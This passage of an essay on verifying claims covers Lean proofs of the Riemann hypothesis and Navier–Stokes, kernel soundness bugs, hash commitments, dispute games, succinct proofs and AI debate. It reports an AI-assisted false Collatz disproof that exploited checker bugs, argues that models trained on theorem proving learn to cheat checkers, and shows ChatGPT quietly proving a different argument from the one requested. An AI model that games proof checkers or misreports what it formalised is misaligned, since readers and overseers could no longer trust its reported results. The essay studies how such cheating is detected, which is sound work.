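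Dozens of people compiled the code, and all of them got the same export file. They ran the checkers on that file instead of on Alpöge's code because Lean code can run other programs while Lean is processing it, so a hostile author could tamper with the computer doing the checking. The export contains only the finished proof and cannot run anything.

Lean's own kernel accepted the export, and so did several independent checkers written in other programming languages. Andrew Sutherland ran the tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the checker Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, hit a computation limit on five files but passed them once Sutherland raised it. He also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms, and put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", as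 Xataka reports. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Such a quick check also avoids most of the trouble with the inspection game, in which checkers stop looking once lies become rare. The check takes half an hour on a powerful computer, and anyone who found a hole in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would quickly become famous. Challengers will therefore look even if they think a flaw is very unlikely.

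The proof's formal standing has changed more slowly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of "active" problems. Its rules normally require publication in a refereed journal, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December 2026 the institute had still not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The wait at least delays payment while challengers look for a flaw.

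Some mathematicians have objected to the announcement without disputing the result. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Checking a proof used to mean following its reasoning, so somebody could explain any result that people accepted. With Lean, people can accept a result before anyone can explain it, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. That is enough for a judge who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a number theorist who hoped to learn why will have to wait until someone extracts an argument from the code.

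### When the checker is wrong

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason to think this unlikely, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel probably won't appear in another. But four months before the announcement, a false proof got past two checkers at once.

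On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" and Lean's kernel accepted it, but the kernel had a bug. When it processed one complicated kind of definition, it left part of the definition unchecked, so that part could contain a nonsensical expression.

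Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. This is a very effective way to refute such a claim, because even readers who are unsure whether the Collatz conjecture is true agree that a checker should not accept a contradiction. The short version also shows where the fault is. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

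Kumar's proof also passed Nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. That bug had been reported and fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so only an out-of-date copy of Nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs turned up within days of each other because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

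The Collatz file got past both checkers because its bad expression exploited a bug in each. Two checkers that each accepted one false proof in a thousand at random would both accept only one in a million, but that calculation doesn't apply to a file that fits both bugs. A second checker still helps, because a cheat has to find a second bug and exploit both in the same proof, though a capable model may be able to do that. The judge should use up-to-date checkers and, where possible, ones with as little shared design as possible. lean4lean is a separate program from Lean's kernel, but it had the same bug because its author had carried over the kernel's way of handling these definitions.

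The checks on the Riemann proof were stronger than those the Collatz file had passed. They used more programs, all run after the July repairs. Con-leche and a checker called con-ron also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is itself consistent. A bug of the July kind would contradict those proofs. There could still be an error in the proofs about the checkers, or in the compilers and hardware that run them.

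People who work on these tools disagree about how much protection this gives. In September 2026 two of them bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a false AI-written proof would survive expert scrutiny within a year. To count, the proof must claim a significant result and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must look at it and discuss it on the community's chat forum, and finding the flaw must still take at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a subtle mistake in the formal claim or a bug in Lean.

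The bettor who expects this to happen has about eight years' experience in formal methods, which uses computers to prove things about programs and mathematics, and also works in computer security. The bettor argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can check the answers. Models trained to pass a test tend to find ways to cheat. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but it is unclear whether anyone was looking for them or whether some were discovered because a model had used them to cheat. The bettor's security work also suggests that every system has holes. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which proofs about software don't cover.

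The other bettor writes and reviews code for Lean's mathematical library, and also expects more bugs and more cheating. He thinks the cheats will be caught quickly because they are brittle. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Most tricks need unusual commands that a text search can find, and experts can examine the exported proof without running any of the author's code. He worries more about a small exploit buried in a very large proof, since models can now easily write 100 million lines. He admits he has thought less about mistakes in the formal claim.

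The Collatz episode does not settle the bet. Three days passed between publication and the short contradiction, which is more than 48 hours, but the first bettor concedes that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, was able to find the cheating. Mathematicians are also likely to suspect a disproof of Collatz because most of them believe the conjecture. A forged proof of something they already believe would be more dangerous, since its conclusion would surprise nobody. The Riemann proof reaches a conclusion most mathematicians already believe and is extremely long, so the number and variety of checks matter more than they would for a short proof of a minor result.

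### When the claim is not the one people think

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it is given. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem stating that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b is true in Lean, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will believe something false. This is a specification gap, a difference between the statement that was checked and the statement people take to be established. The kernel gives no warning of the gap because the proof is valid.

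Some gaps are easy to find. In *MENTA v6*, posted on the Lean forum in May 2025, González announced a full formalisation of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later Michael Rothgang replied with a quote from a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. The theorem therefore established nothing about the real zeta function. Rothgang could find this out by reading the definitions, without following any of the proof.

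The same reasoning explains why the Riemann claim was comparatively safe. The claim takes up one line, but that line uses the definition of the zeta function, which depends on definitions of infinite sums and complex numbers. A mistake in any of these would change what the theorem means. Mathlib's users had been relying on these definitions for other work, so they had many chances to notice a mistake. Sutherland also checked whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of a definition, because some of the expected consequences are likely not to follow from a wrong one.

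Before the claimant submits a proof, a judge should take the claim from a library that others have vetted, or have someone with no stake in the result write it. The person who checks the wording then has to examine one line and its definitions, instead of the 17 million lines a referee would have faced. This protection is much weaker if a new claim needs new definitions, so the judge should put most of the available effort into checking those definitions.

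A formal proof can also fail to match the paper that is supposed to explain it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid or gas can break down in a finite time. It released a written proof and Lean code that, it said, formalised the paper's results. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community ran the code through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

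Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code and found that they did not match. Their simplest illustration uses the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof of this that wrongly factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel was right to accept this proof of a true theorem, but the argument that the user had asked to have formalised was still wrong.

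Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how such systems work. The model keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the claim. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the written argument. If that argument has a mistake, the model has to depart from it to produce a proof the kernel will accept.

In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the size of a certain function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two proofs also control an infinite sum in different ways. A second bound, on the effect of pressure in the fluid, has a different form in the code and a substantially different proof. Neither version simply follows from the other.

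These findings mean that the Lean code no longer supports the chain of reasoning in OpenAI's written proof. One of the proof's lemmas could contain a mistake even though the Lean version compiles, so it needs refereeing like any other proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct. Hansen told Hindustan Times in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that he thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem. The weaker lemma is, if anything, reassuring about the theorem, because the formal proof doesn't need the stronger one.

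OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is consistent with the findings, but OpenAI thereby concedes the main point, since checking one proof provides no evidence for the other. A company that publishes both together lets readers assume that the machine has checked the text they are reading. Buzzard complained at a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies are doing only part of the job.

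Whether OpenAI's theorem is the one people wanted is a separate question. It covers a version of the problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without an outside force, but they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on. Someone who reads only "Navier–Stokes solved" could mistake either result for the other, even if both formal proofs are flawless.

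Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can require settling an arbitrarily hard mathematical question. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, as Bastounis and colleagues did. They describe the manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming, but ChatGPT pointed out each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes once they had told it which passage to examine.

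Claimants could make mismatches between a paper and its Lean proof easier to find by listing, for each lemma in the paper, the Lean theorem meant to correspond to it. A challenger could then pick a lemma and compare two short statements, and a judge could see a mismatch without being able to follow either proof. Until OpenAI supplies such a list, a mathematician who wants to build on the lemma about derivatives should use the version with m + 5, which the kernel has checked, or work through the paper's argument for m + 4 by hand.

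## Fixing a claim in advance and finding its false step

When Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code, both were already published, so OpenAI could not change either unnoticed. Most claimants have more freedom. A doctor who invents a diagnosis, for example, can adjust the story after each negative test, which makes the lie easy to sustain. Cryptographers prevent this by making claimants fix their story before anyone questions it. If the claim is about a computation, they can also show a judge exactly which step is false.

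### Committing to a message

The usual tool for fixing a claim in advance is a hash function, a procedure anyone can run to turn a file of any length into a short string called a hash. One version of SHA-3, a US government standard, turns a whole book into 56 characters, and changing one comma in the book gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

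Suppose a builder wants to bid £4,200 for a job without letting rivals see the figure. She could publish the hash of "4200" before the deadline and the bid itself afterwards. This fixes her bid but doesn't hide it, because a rival can hash every whole number up to a million in a few seconds and see which one matches. She therefore adds a random value:

1. She picks a random string r of 256 bits and publishes c = H(r, 4200), where H is the hash function.
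2. After the deadline, she publishes r and 4200.
3. Anyone can hash the two together and check that the result is c.

The value c is a commitment. It is hiding if nobody can learn the message from it. The random string r ensures this, because a rival would have to guess r as well as the message, and r has 2^256 possibilities. The commitment is binding if the builder cannot find another pair, such as a different string and a bid of 3,900, that also gives c. She can choose both pairs herself, so binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, which is any two inputs with the same hash.

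A commitment prevents claimants from changing a message once they have seen the rival bids, the test results or the challenger's questions. It does not show that the message is true, since a doctor can commit to an invented diagnosis as easily as to a real one. But if a patient asked the doctor to state in advance which test results would rule the diagnosis out, the doctor could not later explain away a negative result by saying tests often miss early disease.

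### Fifteen sealed documents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes only a few of them, because over 99% were still unpatched and the details would have helped attackers. It instead gives SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents, each either a vulnerability report or an exploit. The documents cover web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and other software. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the software's maintainers.

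Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Their explanation of why the hashes are binding is slightly wrong. They cite the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, but that protects the secrecy of the documents. Anthropic can't swap one document for another because it is too hard to find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. For hashes of this length, finding a collision takes about 2^112 attempts, compared with 2^224 to work back to a file. Even 2^112 is far beyond any existing computer, so the commitments are still binding.

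On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. This was probably not a breach, because the deadline for a vulnerability reported on the day of the post was 20 August. However, the post doesn't give the dates when Anthropic reported each vulnerability, so outsiders cannot work out the deadlines. A fixed calendar date for each hash would have been easier to enforce.

Anthropic has since disclosed many bugs in a separate ledger, and some of them look like the ones it committed to in April. As of 2 November, the ledger (Anthropic, 2026) included a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, that lets a guest write outside its memory on the host. This fits the April post's description of a bug in a virtual machine monitor. A FreeBSD flaw that gives ordinary users full control also fits a bug described in the post, and two certificate bugs, in the libraries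 Botan and wolfSSL, could each be the certificate bypass it mentions.

However, the ledger does not link any of its entries to the April hashes. Its hashes would not match the April ones even for the same bug, because it uses a longer version of SHA-3 on a document in a different format. So none of the 15 had been opened by 17 July, and the November ledger does not show any openings either. If Anthropic published the April documents, anyone could check them against the hashes in seconds.

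An opened document would still show only that Anthropic had it in April. It is often easy to check whether the bug is real, because a program that exploits it serves as a certificate that a maintainer can run to see whether the software crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they found with an earlier model and sent to Firefox proved to be real. It is harder to establish how much a bug matters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at bugs that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

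### Committing to everything and revealing the winner

A claimant can also cheat by making many commitments. Ten football matches that cannot end in a draw have 1,024 possible sets of results. A claimant who commits to all 1,024 under different names before the matches can afterwards open only the correct one. Anyone who sees only that commitment will think the claimant predicted all ten results. Checking it more carefully won't reveal the trick, because the commitment is genuine.

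The remedy is to count every commitment. The judge records them on a public list that nobody can delete from, and counts a commitment as wrong if its maker doesn't open it by the deadline. The fraudster then has one success and 1,023 failures. If people can easily register under new names, the judge can also require a deposit for each commitment and return it only if the message proves correct.

Anthropic follows part of this rule in its ledger, which held 7,349 commitments on 2 November. In *About this dashboard* (2026), it promises never to remove a hash. If it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn. But if it withdraws the finding before revealing it, the document stays sealed, and outsiders see only a hash and a date.

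Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736 nearly five months after the April announcement. Withdrawn or duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones, so he questioned Anthropic's figure that 91.4% of the findings reviewed were real. His inference is unsafe because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, which changes the hash. But outsiders can't tell edits from retractions while the documents are sealed. A sceptical judge should count a withdrawn entry as a failure unless Anthropic opens it or points to its replacement.

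The ledger's dates are also weak evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says this date can be earlier than when it computed or published the hash. A commitment proves that a document existed on a given day only if somebody else had a copy of the hash by then. A claimant can arrange this by sending the hash to a time-stamping service or printing it in a newspaper.

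Deadlines also have to be firm. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) found in June that ten entries were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day limit. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and other exceptions, often for the good reason that publishing an unpatched bug endangers users. But these exceptions mean that outsiders cannot treat a late opening as evidence that something is wrong.

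### Checking a long record by sampling

Some claims rest on a long record, such as a million expense claims or every step of a computation. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets the claimant commit to the whole record at once and later reveal individual entries for checking. If the claimant hashed the record as a single file instead, the judge would need the whole file to check any part of it.

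The claimant hashes each entry, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. With eight entries, the claimant opens entry 3 by revealing it together with three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The judge hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three in order, and checks that the outcome is the root. A record of about a million entries needs only 20 hashes per opening, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

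The judge can then check entries at random. If a fraction ε of the entries is false and the judge opens k of them, the chance that every opening misses is

(1 − ε)^k

If 1% of a company's expense claims are false and an auditor opens 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. That chance is about the same whether the company has a million claims or a hundred million.

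The auditor must choose the entries unpredictably, after the company has published the root. Auditors sometimes hash the root to produce the entry numbers, which saves a round of messages. But the company can then make a trivial change to the record, get a new root and see which entries it would have to open. With a 4.9% chance of escape, it would need about 20 attempts to find a root that hides the fraud. To make this search impractical, the auditor has to reduce the chance of escape to about 2^−80, which takes about 5,500 openings when 1% of entries are false.

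Sampling is almost useless against a single false entry in a million. An auditor who opens 300 entries has a 99.97% chance of missing it, and would have to open 950,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. This is a serious problem for computations, where one false step can change the result. Suppose a payroll program miscalculates one payment and adds everything else correctly. Every later total follows correctly from the one before, so the record contains exactly one false step, but the final figure is wrong.

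### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A challenger who has run the same computation can find that step quickly. Suppose two parties each add up eight numbers, and one of them cheats:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number to add | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Honest total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| Dishonest total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 26 | 32 |

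The parties disagree about the final total, and the judge doesn't know whom to believe. The judge asks both for their total after step 4. Both answer 9, so they first disagree at a later step. After step 6 they have 23 and 24, so they first disagree at step 5 or step 6. After step 5 both have 14. The judge then checks step 6 by adding 9 to 14, gets 23, and rules against the party who claimed 24.

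Each question halves the disputed stretch, so eight steps take three questions and 2^40 steps take 40. A judge running a million steps a second would need almost 13 days to repeat all 2^40 steps, but only has to run one of them. The parties always agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. Whatever the cheat claims about the midpoint, this will still be true of one of the two halves, so the cheat cannot escape by answering cleverly.

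Both parties commit to their whole list of states before the questions begin, so neither can change an earlier answer. In a real program the state includes everything in memory, perhaps many gigabytes, so the parties also make a Merkle tree of the memory and exchange only its root. To check the final step, the judge needs one instruction and the few memory cells it uses. The parties reveal these and prove them against the root they agreed on.

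Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this into a practical system in *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (2011). In their arrangement, called refereed delegation, a customer with a weak computer sends the same job to several servers and, if they disagree, uses their conflicting claims to determine which are wrong. The customer is certain to get the right answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which, and nobody can find collisions in the hash function. They built a prototype that worked on ordinary Windows programs.

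The guarantee disappears if all the servers give the same wrong answer, because then there is no dispute. They might collude, or they might share a bug, as Lean's kernel and lean4lean did. A judge should choose servers with different owners and, if possible, different software.

Honest parties must also get identical results, which is a problem for language models. Computers round off when they add decimals, so the order of addition matters. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different graphics cards add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies running the same model can get different results, and the judge would wrongly rule against one of them. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025), which adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, addresses this with a software library that fixes the order of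 the additions on all hardware.

The game also needs a judge who can check the last step mechanically. Arguments in ordinary language have no step that can be checked this way, so debates before a human judge are harder to make reliable.

### Deposits, delays and idle watchers

Blockchains use this dispute game to protect large sums of money. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, thousands of computers repeat every transaction, which makes computation expensive. A rollup is a service that processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results and a commitment to the chain. In an optimistic rollup, the chain accepts a result if nobody challenges it for about a week. If somebody does, the chain acts as the judge and runs the single disputed step.

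Both sides put down a deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs. The forfeited deposit is the penalty L in the payoff inequality. The chain holds back withdrawals until the week is over. The winner normally gets only part of the loser's deposit, because otherwise a cheat who saw a challenge coming could challenge their own false claim from a second account and recover the whole deposit.

An attacker who is willing to lose deposits can still cause delay, even though the dispute game guarantees that the honest side wins. In early versions of Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, disputes were between two parties at a time. An attacker with ten deposits could therefore challenge an honest result ten times in succession, lose each time, and hold up everyone's withdrawals for perhaps ten weeks. The attacker might profit from this delay if they had bet on the rollup's failure.

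Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, changed the rules in *BoLD* (2024) so that honest parties can defend their claim together against every rival claim at once, instead of one after another. They can do this because a computation has only one correct sequence of states, so they all commit to the same one. Anyone may make the next move on their behalf. The protocol also times moves like a chess clock, which limits a dispute to about two challenge periods no matter how many deposits the attacker has.

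In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), Nehab and Teixeira instead propose a tournament that pairs rival claims and eliminates the losers, so an honest party facing 1,000 false claims needs to win about ten matches. The simplest version takes longer than BoLD against a determined attacker, but it requires much less money from the honest side. When Arbitrum adopted BoLD in 2025, it required a deposit of 3,600 ether, worth millions of dollars, from anyone who posted a claim. Honest participants can pool their money, but if they can't raise enough, they can't challenge a false claim.

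The watchers also need a reason to keep watching. To spot a false result, a watcher has to repeat the entire computation, and if the deposits work, there will hardly ever be a false result to find. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). It is the inspection game again, made harder because every watcher can hope that another will do the checking.

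A rollup can go unwatched more often when more users are able to watch it. Suppose watching costs each user 1, and each expects to lose 10 if nobody watches. With two users, the equilibrium is for each to watch 90% of the time, which leaves the rollup unwatched 1% of the time. With ten users, each watches only about 23% of the time, and the rollup is unwatched 7.7% of the time. With 100 users, it is unwatched 9.8% of the time. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this pattern in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. A rollup with many users should therefore pay particular people to watch.

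The rollup then has to check that the watchers are running the computation. In *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed that the system plant errors and pay a large reward to whoever finds one. Edward Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, proposed that each watcher hash the correct result together with a personal key and respond publicly if the hash falls below a set value, which happens only occasionally. A watcher who hasn't run the computation can't tell when a response is due, and loses a deposit for missing one. The claimant has to keep the result hidden behind a commitment until the watchers have responded, because otherwise they could copy it.

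### Proofs that need no challenger

A claimant can avoid the need for waiting and watchers by supplying a succinct proof, a short certificate that a long computation was done correctly. Many of these proofs rely on the same random openings as the audit of expense claims. They avoid the audit's weakness by rewriting the record so that one false step causes errors in a large part of it.

Suppose the record consists of two numbers, 5 and 7. The claimant treats them as the first two points on a straight line and writes out 100 points: 5, 7, 9, 11 and so on. If the claimant changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 6, 7, 8, 9 and so on, which matches the old one only at the second point. Changing one of the two numbers therefore changes 99 of the 100 entries, so a checker who opens one entry at random has a 99% chance of finding a difference.

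Real proofs use more complicated curves. The judge doesn't know the correct values in advance, so the claimant has to show that the entries satisfy equations that hold along the whole curve only if every step of the computation was right. If a false step makes half the long record fail the test, ε is one half, and the probability that 80 openings all miss the failures is 2^−80. The claimant also has to prove that all or nearly all the entries lie on such a curve, which takes more openings.

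A succinct proof can show that a particular language model produced a particular output. The company running the model first commits to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's question. The company can keep the weights secret, and customers who pay for an expensive model can be sure they aren't getting a cheaper one. The proof doesn't show that the answer is true.

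Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a company that controls the randomness can run the model until it gives a convenient answer, then prove that this answer came from the model it had committed to. To prevent this, the company and the customer should each contribute to the random numbers, with the company committing to its share before it sees the customer's.

These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes on a graphics card. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. A similar card runs the pass in about a second or less, so proving it took hundreds of times as long as running it. One pass over the finished text can cover a whole answer, because it gives the model's prediction at every position. If proving time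 grows in proportion to model size, proving an answer from a model with ten times as many parameters would take up to two and a half hours.

Newer methods are faster. *zkGPT* (2025) proved a pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. This is still too slow for a service that handles millions of questions a day. With less computation, a company could commit to all the day's answers in a Merkle tree and prove a random sample. If it used a different model for 1% of its answers, proving 300 would expose this about 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take 75 hours on one card. The sample would probably miss a company that switched models for only one important customer.

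### If the mathematics gives way

Commitments, dispute games and succinct proofs all rest on the assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. Cryptographers believe that finding a collision in SHA-3 is hard because experts have tried for years and failed, but nobody has proved it. A cryptographic commitment binds only a claimant who cannot break the hash function, so a claimant with exceptional mathematical ability is a particular worry. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is valid if it passes a sound kernel, however clever its author is.

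SHA-1 was once a standard hash function, but in 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Someone able to produce such a pair could commit to both documents at once and later reveal whichever was more convenient. Outsiders would see one valid opening and have no reason to suspect another.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two well-studied systems. The more serious attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), weakens HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. It reduces the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Finding the attack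 took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

The other attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it builds on earlier work that needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as "very different in quality".

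Neither attack breaks anything in use. HAWK is only a candidate, its larger keys remain impractical to attack, and full AES is unaffected. Anthropic also reports improvements of less than tenfold on known attacks against the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. Poseidon matters because many succinct proofs use it, but even a tenfold improvement removes only about three bits of a hash function's security. Anthropic protects its own commitments with SHA-3 and reports no attack on it.

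The speed of the work is more worrying than the individual results. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks on which Anthropic and several universities tested five AI models. The models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes, and six to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) calls these "still early results" but worth watching.

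Claims to have broken a cryptographic scheme also differ in how easily others can refute them. A sceptic can test a program that carries out the HAWK attack by generating a key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the argument before they trusted it. A false claim of that kind would take a lot of work to refute.

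Anyone who relies on a commitment should therefore leave a wide security margin. If a new attack halved the exponent for collisions, the number of attempts needed to find a collision for Anthropic's April hashes would fall from 2^112 to 2^56, which is within reach of rented computers. For the longer SHA-3 hashes in its later ledger, the number would fall from 2^256 to 2^128, which is still out of reach. A claimant can also publish two hashes of the same document using unrelated functions, so that a cheat would need a pair of documents that collide under both. If a hash function begins to look weak before the opening date, the claimant should commit again with a stronger one while the old commitment is still binding.

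## Cross-examining a claimant in a structured debate

A dispute over a computation can be narrowed to one step that a machine can run. If two AI systems disagree about whether a drug works or whom a company should hire, a person has to settle the last step because no machine can. Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 debate game for such questions. The two systems narrow their disagreement to one small point, and a human who could not have judged the whole question decides it.

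### Following one line of argument

The game has four rules:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss.

Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

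The judge heard only about passports, not about beaches or prices. Each debater had a reason to attack the other's weakest point, because refuting one statement is enough to win. A debater who changes answers also loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob would have won, because Bali was already a better answer than her original one.

The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are skilled, that path is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and judge who is probably stronger. The debating systems learn by playing each other many times, with wins as the reward. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate, in the hope that the system has learned that false answers lose debates.

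Irving and colleagues list several ways this could fail. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute, so they suggest having two copies of the same model debate. The judge may also refuse to give up a false belief, however good Bob's argument is.

### What an ideal debate could settle

To work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast computer program H, which answers yes or no. The more rounds of debate H hears about a question q, the harder the questions it can settle:

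| Who speaks | The answer to q is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) accepts | P |
| Alice | there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an x for which H(q, x, y) accepts whatever y Bob chooses | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob for many rounds | Alice has a reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

NP covers claims with a certificate, such as a factorisation. PSPACE is thought to be much larger. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in any game with a limited number of moves.

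Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question the judge could not compute. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must give a count for each half of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first count is right but the second is one too high, so Bob, her opponent, picks the second. She splits that range, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After four more choices, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 7 × 13 = 91.

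This resembles the game for finding a false step in a computation, but Bob needs to know which half contains the lie. For primes up to 10^100, the debate takes about 330 rounds, which a judge could manage. But Bob has to count the primes in each range exactly, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10^50 steps. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

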